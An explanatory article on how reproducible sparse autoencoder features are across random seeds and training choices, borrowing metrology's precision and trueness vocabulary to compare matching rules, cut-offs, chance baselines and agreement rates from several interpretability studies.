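# Reproducibility of sparse autoencoder features across random seeds and training choices

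## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of measurement precision

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned directions. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as percent signs or legal citations. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work by examining their internal parts. However, every SAE starts from random weights, and two SAEs that differ only in those starting weights learn partly different lists. Chemists and physicists have exact terms for a similar problem, in which repeating a measurement gives a slightly different answer.

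### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 4,096 in the larger Llama 3 8B. Each layer also contains a feedforward block, or MLP, whose hidden units are the model's neurons. A neuron produces one number per token and "fires" when that number is far from zero.

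The obvious way to find out what a model represents is to note which inputs make each neuron fire, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on inputs with no apparent connection. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network without enough neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, so long as the concepts rarely interfere. If so, the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, each a mixture of many neurons. SAEs are an attempt to find these directions.

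Researchers again dispute whether neurons are hard to read. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its early evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supported this argument with a technical study that found neurons sparse and easy to describe. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of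 their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Two groups that study the same model examine the same neurons, but they may find different SAE directions. An SAE is a second network, trained separately from the model, and the directions it learns can change from run to run.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

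Write x for an activation vector. An SAE processes it in three steps. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a vector of offsets e, which gives one score for every entry in the SAE's list:

z = Ex + e

A sparsity step, σ, then sets most of these scores to zero:

f = σ(z)

The decoder multiplies each surviving score by a direction and adds up the results, along with a constant vector d:

x̂ = Df + d

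The columns of D are the directions, which together form the dictionary, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The dictionary usually has many times as many directions as x has dimensions, so there are generally infinitely many ways to combine them into the same vector. The sparsity step matters because it rules out most of these combinations by allowing only a few directions in each.

Training adjusts E, e, D and d to make a loss as small as possible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, write its general form as

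L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty S on codes that are not sparse, weighted by λ, which the researcher sets. A larger λ makes the codes sparser but the reconstruction worse.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The older standard design uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone, together with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values in f. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 3.1, −1.0 and 1.4. ReLU turns them into 0.2, 3.1, 0 and 1.4, and the penalty is λ times 4.7. If the entry with score 0.2 does little for the reconstruction, training tends to push it to zero. The number of active entries varies from token to token, and the penalty weighs on strong entries as well as weak ones. (The standard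 recipe also fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking its scores and lengthening its directions.)

TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 2 the same four scores become 0, 3.1, 0 and 1.4. Because this rule guarantees sparsity, the loss needs only the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses this design for most of its experiments. Other variants, including Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, change the sparsity step differently.

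The person who trains the SAE chooses the dictionary size and k (or λ), and no known property of the language model determines either one. Paulo and Belrose used 32,768 directions in their main dictionaries for Pythia 160M and about 131,000 in their dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Song and colleagues used up to 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B, and they warn that TopK SAEs can be sensitive to the choice of k.

A latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary, consisting of an encoder vector that determines when the entry fires and a decoder vector that it adds to the reconstruction. A feature is the concept or pattern that researchers take the latent to represent. Paulo and Belrose distinguish the two because each latent belongs to a single SAE, while several SAEs can share a feature. In one of their examples, a latent from the first training run fired on percent symbols after numbers, and a latent from the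 second run did much the same. The two latents had different weights and different positions in their dictionaries but shared one feature. Another language model wrote the descriptions by summarising samples of text on which each latent fired.

If you train the same SAE again on the same activations and change only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, the new dictionary contains only some of the old features, along with some new ones. For the Llama 3 8B dictionary, Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds had only 30% of features in common. It is therefore unclear which of the two dictionaries, if either, describes the model.

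### Precision and trueness

Measurement science splits that question into precision, which is how closely repeated readings agree, and trueness, which is how close their average is to the true value. If a scale gives readings of 101.9, 102.0 and 102.1 grams for a 100-gram weight, it has good precision but poor trueness. A scale that gives 97, 99 and 104 grams has poor precision but good trueness, because the readings average exactly 100 grams.

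The reference text for these terms is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It defines *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. It defines *measurement trueness* as the closeness of agreement between the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements and a reference value. Random error reduces precision, and systematic error reduces trueness. ISO 5725-1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), draws the same distinction and reserves the word "accuracy" for the two together.

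Nobody has a reference list of the features in a real language model, so researchers cannot directly measure the trueness of an SAE's dictionary. Anyone with enough computing power can measure precision by training a second dictionary and comparing it with the first, but this comparison cannot show that either dictionary is right. Song and colleagues, who want researchers to report such comparisons routinely, say that highly consistent dictionaries can still yield explanations that are plausible but do not reflect what the model does.

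### Three conditions for repeating a measurement

How closely repeated measurements agree depends on what changes between them, so a precision figure means little without its conditions. *Precision*, a glossary entry for geochemical analysts, illustrates this with X-ray fluorescence, a technique for identifying the elements in a sample. Measuring one material repeatedly over an afternoon gives a laboratory's repeatability, and spreading the measurements over six months gives its intermediate precision. Sending the material to ten other laboratories and combining the results gives the technique's reproducibility.

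Under JCGM's formal definition of the *repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same over a short period. The intermediate condition keeps the procedure and location the same over a longer period, but other things can change, such as operators, calibrations or instruments. Under the reproducibility condition, the locations, operators and measuring systems all differ. ISO describes repeatability and reproducibility as the extremes of least and most variation in results, with all other conditions in between.

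For SAEs, the object being measured is one layer of one language model, the measurement procedure is the training recipe, and the result is a dictionary.

| Condition | In a laboratory | In SAE training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same procedure, operators, instrument and place, over a short time | Same model, layer, data and recipe; only the seed changes |
| Intermediate precision | Same procedure and place over a longer time; operators, calibrations or instruments may change | One group changes the seed and also training choices, such as dictionary size, sparsity or data |
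| Reproducibility | Different places, operators and instruments | Different groups train dictionaries for the same model and layer |

The analogy with measurement precision is good but not perfect. Repeated measurements in a chemistry laboratory vary however carefully the analyst works, but running the same SAE training program twice with the same seed produces the same dictionary, apart from small numerical effects of the hardware. A researcher therefore has to change the seed to see any further variation. Studies also differ in what the seed controls. Paulo and Belrose trained every SAE on the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights, while other studies also used the seed to shuffle the data.

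The middle row is the loosest fit, because intermediate precision assumes one fixed procedure, and someone could fairly object that an SAE with twice as many latents is a different procedure. The bottom row is also ambiguous, because the official definitions differ. ISO requires all laboratories to use the same method, whereas JCGM allows different measuring systems to use different procedures. Two groups that train a TopK SAE and a ReLU SAE on the same layer would therefore meet JCGM's definition but not ISO's. The sensible remedy is to state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not, as JCGM already recommends for reproducibility.

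The kind of result also differs. ISO 5725-1 covers only methods that return a single value on a continuous scale, such as a concentration. A dictionary is a list of many thousands of directions, and the question about any one feature is often whether it is present. Metrologists class yes-or-no and category results, such as blood group, as nominal properties, and their vocabulary is being extended to cover them. *Intermediate precision condition*, from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, restates the intermediate condition for examinations of such properties. The third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* dates from 2008, and the JCGM agreed at its *28th Meeting* (2026) to put a fourth to a vote. The ISO/IEC draft of the fourth edition keeps the three precision conditions and adds a chapter on nominal properties.

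### Claims that rest on one dictionary

Interpretability researchers often report that a model "has a feature for" something. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for general readers, describes dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as uncovering how a model represents ideas like "friendship", "screwdrivers" or "Paris". The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet. The discussion under the LessWrong post *i am the golden gate bridge* links to Anthropic's public catalogue, which presents features separately for each training run, so each latent in it belongs to one particular dictionary.

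Most claims of this form rest on one SAE trained with one seed. In the terms of the table, they are single measurements with no estimate of precision. That may be harmless when showing that some latent responds to bridges, but it matters more when someone plans to act on the result. Song and colleagues point out that using SAE features to steer a model, remove a bias or make the model unlearn dangerous knowledge assumes that the features are reasonably well defined across runs, and that severe inconsistency could turn such analyses into artefacts of the seed. Paulo and Belrose trace through the earlier literature the hope of listing every feature in a model to verify a safety property, such as that the model will never lie. This hope depends most on the assumption of consistent features, because if the list changes with the seed, at least one version must be incomplete.

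Agreement between SAEs can also mislead when they were all trained from the same seed. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models. One group of researchers had matched its features between adjacent layers with encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. They think the encouraging results probably depended on this, since SAEs with a common starting point may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the language model.

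## How features from two training runs are matched and counted

To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair up their latents, score how similar each pair is and reduce the scores to one number. Researchers use different rules for these steps, so the same two dictionaries can have an agreement rate of 50% under one set of rules and 75% under another.

### Similarity between two latents

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling an SAE's latents, while keeping each encoder vector paired with its decoder vector, does not change the function the SAE computes. Latent 12 in one dictionary therefore has no special connection to latent 12 in another, so researchers have to compare every latent in the first with every latent in the second.

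The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only direction matters. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most studies compare decoder vectors.

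Some studies ignore the sign. Song and colleagues take the absolute value because they treat two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering, stretching or flipping the directions turns one into the other. This makes sense if latents can have negative activations, but in most SAEs they can't, so a direction and its opposite are not interchangeable, and the absolute value could count them as a match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign.

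### One-to-one pairs or nearest neighbours

There are two common ways to choose each latent's partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent in the first dictionary its most similar latent in the second, even if several latents share a partner.

Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching can give different results. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.30 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Under nearest-neighbour matching, A1 and A2 both match B1, and both matches look good. Under one-to-one matching, only one of them can be paired with B1. Pairing A1 with B1 gives a total similarity of 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, and pairing A2 with B1 gives 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15. The algorithm maximises the total, so it pairs A2 with B1 and leaves A1 with a poor match, even though A1 and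 B1 are the most similar pair.

Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching on principle, but they found that the fraction of shared features hardly changed when they used nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 97.8% of the features matched by at least one method were matched by both.

Computation is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a matching method. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary size makes it take about eight times as long. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 dictionaries in their main experiment, chose nearest neighbours partly because it needs much less computation.

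Duplicates are a bigger problem, which one-to-one matching does not solve. If both dictionaries contain many near-copies of the same direction, matching can pair these copies with each other and raise the average similarity. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Beyond SAEs* while developing a new training method on CLIP, a model that processes images. One version had an average similarity of 0.85 between seeds, but nearly half of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. The finished version had almost no duplicates and scored 0.78. Removing the duplicates from the version that scored 0.85 lowered its score, so they accounted for part of the higher figure.

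### The cut-off and the count

The Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner, including latents that have no real counterpart. Researchers therefore count only pairs whose cosine similarity passes a cut-off, usually 0.7. At that cut-off, two matching directions can be up to about 46 degrees apart. The agreement rate is the fraction of latents in the dictionary whose match passes the cut-off.

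Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities fall into two clusters, one high and one low. The high pairs tend to fire in similar contexts and have similar descriptions, while the low pairs are usually unrelated. For example, the two percent-sign latents described earlier had a similarity of 0.75. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.44, one latent fired on abbreviated place names and institutions in legal citations and the other on punctuation marks. (The researchers picked these examples for contrast, so they are not typical pairs.)

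Their own rule is stricter than a single cut-off. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if it meets two conditions:

- Both runs pair the same two latents.
- The similarity is at least 0.7 for the encoder vectors and also for the decoder vectors.

The encoder and decoder start as copies of each other but can diverge during training, so two latents might add similar directions to the reconstruction while responding to different inputs. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from this rule.

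Paulo and Belrose found that pairs on which the two runs agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, against 0.33 for the others, so most pairs that fail the first condition would probably fail the cut-off too. But a pair can meet the first condition and still not be a good match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that under ideal conditions the encoder and decoder pairings become identical as the training data grows. They also show that with limited data, both pairings can choose the same partner for a feature even though the similarity is only moderate.

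*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores: the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, the fraction of latents for which this similarity is above 0.7, and the fraction that pass the strict rule. The second score is always at least as high as the third, because every latent that passes the strict rule also has a nearest-neighbour similarity above 0.7. A reader who compares the second score from one paper with the third from another could easily mistake a difference in rules for a difference in the dictionaries.

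The agreement rate also depends on whether the denominator includes dead latents, which stop working during training and almost never fire. The same study leaves out latents whose encoder and decoder vectors have a similarity of 0.1 or less, treating this as a sign of collapse. If 450 of 1,000 latents have a match and 100 of the others are dead, the agreement rate is 45% with the dead latents and 50% without them.

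### Averages and reappearance probabilities

Song and colleagues avoid the cut-off by averaging. Their score, PW-MCC, is the mean absolute cosine similarity under the best one-to-one pairing. For dictionaries A and A′ with n latents each, it is

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) max_M Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈M |⟨aᵢ, a′ⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ⱼ‖)

Here M ranges over all one-to-one pairings, and aᵢ and a′ⱼ are the decoder directions of the paired latents. For more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs.

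Suppose two dictionaries have four latents each, and the best pairing gives similarities of 0.95, 0.81, 0.69 and 0.20. The PW-MCC is their mean, 0.66. Two of the four pairs pass a cut-off of 0.7, so the agreement rate is 50%. At a cut-off of 0.6, the third pair also passes and the rate is 75%. If another seed had given that pair 0.71 instead of 0.69, the rate at the 0.7 cut-off would also have been 75%, but the mean would have risen by only 0.005.

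Different sets of matches can also have nearly the same mean. If four matched pairs each had a similarity of 0.66, their PW-MCC would be almost the same as in the example above, but their agreement rate would be 0% at a threshold of 0.7 and 100% at 0.6. The dictionaries above have two features in common and one that is clearly missing, whereas these would have four loose resemblances, and it would be hard to say whether any of them was the same feature.

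The two kinds of score are closely related because averaging the match rate over every cut-off from 0 to 1 gives the mean similarity, a fact used in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026). A pair with a similarity of 0.81 passes every cut-off up to 0.81, so it contributes 0.81 to the average. An agreement rate is one point on the curve of match rate against cut-off, and PW-MCC is the area under that curve for the pairs in the best matching. Publishing the whole curve would be more informative and would take no extra work once the similarities are known.

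Neither score says much about an individual feature. For this, Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a reappearance probability. They train N + 1 SAEs that differ only in seed and choose one as the anchor. For each anchor feature i, they count how many of the other N dictionaries contain at least one latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Calling this count Xᵢ, the estimate is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

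In their main experiment N was 95, so a feature that reappeared in 76 of the other dictionaries would have an estimated probability of 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04. They call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (91 or more reappearances) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

The average of these probabilities over all anchor features equals the average agreement rate between the anchor and the other dictionaries, under nearest-neighbour matching. But the individual values contain information that a single comparison cannot provide. An agreement rate of 50% could mean that half of the features always reappear and the other half never do, or that every feature reappears half of the time. With only two dictionaries these cases look the same. (Analytical chemists have related measures for yes-or-no tests, called accordance and concordance.)

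### What chance alone would give

Every latent has a nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so even two dictionaries of random directions have an average similarity above zero. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for d = 768. The largest of F draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the mean. The best match among F random directions is therefore about

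√(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, this gives √(2 × 9.70 / 768), or about 0.16. The formula slightly overestimates the average at these sizes; the exact value is closer to 0.14. The number of dimensions matters much more than the size of the dictionary. Quadrupling F raises the estimate only to 0.17, while reducing d to 128 with the original F raises it to 0.39.

Chance therefore affects average similarities much more than counts of matching features. With 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero, so chance explains essentially none of an agreement rate at that cut-off, but it adds perhaps 0.14 to an average similarity. In very small spaces, both measures become unreliable. One of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests has 16 features in eight dimensions, where the best of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of almost 0.7.

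Liu argues in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* that scores should be calibrated against chance. Liu derived the expected best match between random dictionaries from the statistics of random unit vectors, and the predictions came within 0.03% of the values measured for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then trained SAEs on a small model that does arithmetic. Their reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but agreement between seeds was then no better than between random dictionaries. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. That is only 2.44 times the chance level, which is relatively high because the model has just 128 dimensions. On Pythia-410M, which has more dimensions, dictionaries of every size Liu tried reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance after enough training.

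Multiples of chance can also mislead, because the maximum possible multiple depends on the chance level. If 0.73 is 2.44 times chance, the chance level is about 0.30, and even identical dictionaries could only reach 3.3 times chance. In a larger space the chance level is lower, so the maximum is higher. A fairer scale would subtract the chance level from the score and divide by one minus the chance level, as statisticians often do when they measure agreement between two raters. On that scale, 0.73 becomes about 0.61.

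Comparing agreement with a random baseline also cannot expose every false signal. Liu found that restarting latents that had stopped firing, as some training recipes do, raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, after which it fell below the level of a run without restarts. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned. Because 0.888 is almost three times the chance level, the comparison alone would have given no reason to doubt it.

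*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* extends the idea by giving every agreement score its own random-dictionary baseline. This makes sense because chance affects each score differently. For instance, one-to-one matching of random dictionaries gives a lower average than nearest-neighbour matching, since several latents cannot share the same partner. The study also treats scores from different pairs of seeds as dependent, because pairs can share a dictionary. With three dictionaries, each one appears in two of the three pairs. Error bars that ignored this dependence would usually be too small.

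As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cut-offs, few of these SAEs' features were stable across seeds, while SAEs trained on the pretrained GPT-2 kept a large stable set. This is a harder test than a comparison with random directions, because the control SAEs went through the same training and could pick up any regularities that come from the text and the architecture alone. The result is good evidence that the stable features depend on what the model has learned.

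### How a cut-off flips verdicts

With a hard cut-off, a tiny change in similarity can make a shared feature count as missing. Tajfar and Tajfar measured how often this happens in a small synthetic test with known true features. They drew 384 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding three of them. They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents from three seeds. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent had an absolute cosine of 0.927 or more with it, a cut-off they calculated from the spacing of the true features.

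After 10,000 training steps, 55% of the features were recovered with at least one seed but not with all three, but the average similarity between each feature and its best latent was about 0.90 for every seed and differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds. For any two seeds, 134 to 151 features were recovered with one but not the other. Most of these gains and losses cancelled out, so the total number recovered differed by only 12 to 43.

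The 55% figure is close to a worst case, because the average similarity of 0.90 was just below the cut-off and many features could cross it by chance. At a cut-off of 0.8, the SAEs recovered 97% to 98% of the features with every seed, and at most 7% of the features could have changed status. The test also compared dictionaries with known features. Comparing two trained dictionaries might give more flips or fewer, since both sides of each pair can then change. In language models too, match results can easily change when many similarities lie close to the cut-off. A cut-off between two well-separated clusters of similarities is fairly safe.

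Changing the cut-off seems to affect the ranking of SAE designs less than it affects the rates themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis of several designs with a range of cut-offs. A higher cut-off always meant fewer stable features and more unstable ones, but the order of the designs stayed the same. Standard ReLU SAEs were the most stable, and TopK and BatchTopK were almost indistinguishable. A claim that one design is more stable than another is therefore safer than a claim that a particular feature is stable, because, as the researchers note, the size and membership of their stable set depend on the cut-off.

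### Agreement in when latents fire

Decoder similarity takes little computation because it requires only the weights of the two SAEs. But people usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires, and two latents with similar decoder directions may fire on different inputs. The encoder condition in Paulo and Belrose's rule only partly addresses this. In a TopK SAE, for example, whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores.

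A more direct test is to run the same inputs through both SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well the dictionaries agree by the average absolute cosine after matching. It separately measures how well the codes agree, which are the activations each SAE assigns to an input. One of its code measures is intersection over union. If each SAE has ten active latents on an input and six of them correspond, the two sets contain 14 different latents, counting each matched pair once, and the score is 6/14, or 0.43.

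Choi and colleagues instead calculate how strongly the activations of two matched latents correlate across many inputs. Confusingly, they call this score MCC, the abbreviation that Song and colleagues use for a score based on decoder directions. The two scores can give very different impressions of the same dictionaries, as Choi and colleagues' results for CLIP show:

| SAE design | Decoder similarity | Correlation of activations |
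|---|---|---|
| ConSDL (Choi and colleagues' own method) | 0.780 | 0.744 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.276 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.588 |
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| ReLU | 0.525 | 0.417 |
| BatchTopK | 0.480 | 0.437 |
| Matryoshka | 0.271 | 0.184 |

MP-SAE, which selects its active latents one at a time, ranks second on decoder similarity but second to last on activation similarity. Duplicate latents may be part of the reason, since Choi and colleagues found many in MP-SAE dictionaries. If a dictionary contains two nearly identical latents, the SAE from one training run may activate the first on a given input while the SAE from another run activates the second, so the decoder directions match well but the activations don't.

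Choi and colleagues also checked whether the pairing method was responsible for their results. They recorded the average activation of every latent on each of 50,000 images and paired the latents by the similarity of these records, ignoring the decoder. The scores changed little. The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of pairing. Under the new pairing, MP-SAE had a decoder similarity of 0.644 but an activation correlation of 0.288. They report that the designs ranked the same under both pairings, although in their figures MP-SAE and iSAE swap places on decoder similarity.

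Longer training does not necessarily close the gap. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raises agreement in decoder directions first, while agreement in activations lags behind. The paper recommends reporting both, along with the reconstruction error and a check against known features or a practical task. Activations are more relevant to claims about what a latent responds to, while the decoder direction matters more for steering a model by adding the latent's decoder vector to the model's activations.

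## Agreement between runs that differ only in random seed

In most published repeatability tests of TopK SAEs on language models, where only the seed changes, between a quarter and well over half of a dictionary's features fail to reappear in the next run. Agreement should be even lower when other training choices also change.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the most recent of these tests. The table sets their main result beside those of three other groups. All of the SAEs in it use TopK. (The residual stream is the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.)

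| Study | Model and location | Latents | Training tokens | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion | 9 | 42% of features shared between two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 96 | Average reappearance probability about 0.75 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | 500 million | 3 | PW-MCC 0.82 |
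| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | 500 million | 2 | PW-MCC 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream, layer 3 | 8,192 | 1 billion | 3 | 64% of latents have a match in both other runs |

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, but they did not test a different order. Retraining an SAE on reshuffled data might therefore give lower agreement than the table shows.

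### How much of a dictionary reappears

After comparing their first two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so some latents must be much more likely to recur than others. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly with more runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero.

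With 96 runs, Gerasimov and colleagues could measure these differences for each feature. They found that 52% of features were stable (present in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (present in at most 5%). The other 38% must have had an average reappearance probability of a little over 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75. Many features thus appear in multiple runs, but not reliably, and a comparison of two dictionaries would classify such a feature as "shared" or "missing" largely by chance.

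Song and colleagues are more optimistic and cite their PW-MCC scores of about 0.8 as evidence that high consistency is achievable. Chance explains little of these scores, since random dictionaries of the same sizes would score below 0.2. However, the scores are best cases, because the team tried six sparsity settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC.

Song and colleagues' PW-MCC of 0.82 and Paulo and Belrose's agreement rate of 42% for the same language model conflict less than they appear to. Song and colleagues found that 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would lower that share, and requiring the encoder vectors to match as well would lower it further. Paulo and Belrose also used a larger dictionary and a different part of the model. Lim and colleagues found that 67% of latents had a match in both other runs on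 the residual stream of Pythia 160M, using 12,288 latents and a cut-off of 0.7 for decoder vectors only.

High similarity seems to mean that two latents represent the same thing. Song and colleagues had a language model describe matched latents from two runs and rate how alike the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs of latents with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. The ratings cover only 20 pairs in each of five similarity ranges, but they rise steadily from one range to the next.

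Whether a feature counts as stable also depends on the number of runs. Lim and colleagues call a feature stable if it has a match in both of two other runs. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.8 would pass this test 64% of the time, but it would almost never reach the 91 matches out of 95 that Gerasimov and colleagues require. Lim and colleagues' figure of 64% for Pythia 70M therefore doesn't show that its features are more stable than those of GPT-2, for which the stricter test gave 52%.

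Agreement also varies between models and layers. Gerasimov and colleagues compared three models with the dictionary size fixed at 16,384:

| Model | Layer | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48% | 3% |
| Pythia 160M | 4 | 42% | 14% |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia 160M | 10 | 46% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56% | 1% |
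| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68% | 0.5% |

Gemma 2 2B is by far the largest of the three models and has the most stable features. This seems to contradict Paulo and Belrose, who found that smaller models tend to have more shared features. Their lowest figure, 30%, came from Llama 3 8B. But they used larger dictionaries for larger models, and larger dictionaries agreed less in their tests. The low figure for Llama may therefore reflect the size of its dictionary more than that of the model.

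Agreement rates can be hard to repeat. In a blog post before the paper, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported that 53% of features were shared in what appears to be the same experiment that later gave 42%. The model, MLP, dictionary size, number of training tokens and matching rule are the same. Random variation among 32,768 latents would normally move the rate by less than one percentage point, so something else must have changed. Gerasimov and colleagues report 52% stable features for GPT-2 layer 7 in one comparison and 45% in another with the same dictionary size. Neither group explains the difference. So a gap of ten percentage points between two papers is probably too small to support a conclusion.

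Much larger gaps also occur. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that fewer than 2% of features in ordinary TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M passed the strict rule. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run was at most 0.32, whereas Lim and colleagues obtained 0.79 for the same model and layer. The lower-scoring dictionaries were twice as large, but doubling the size has had a much smaller effect elsewhere. Details of the training recipe are a more likely cause, especially as a small penalty on the SAE's weights raised the strict rate to about 35%. An agreement rate measured with one recipe may therefore poorly predict the rate with another, even for the same layer of the same model.

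### Firing frequency

A latent that fires often gives the training process more examples to learn from, so one would expect common features to reappear more reliably than rare ones. Song and colleagues found this pattern when they grouped the matched latents of two TopK SAEs by how often they fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Matched pairs | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
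| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The top and bottom rows, with averages of 0.51 and 0.96, contain only 1% of the pairs. Across the three middle rows, the average rises only from 0.74 to 0.89, and similarities within each row vary widely. The table's figures imply that these frequency groups account for only about 6% of the variation in similarity. Common latents are somewhat more likely to reappear than rare ones, but frequency is a poor predictor of whether a particular latent will reappear.

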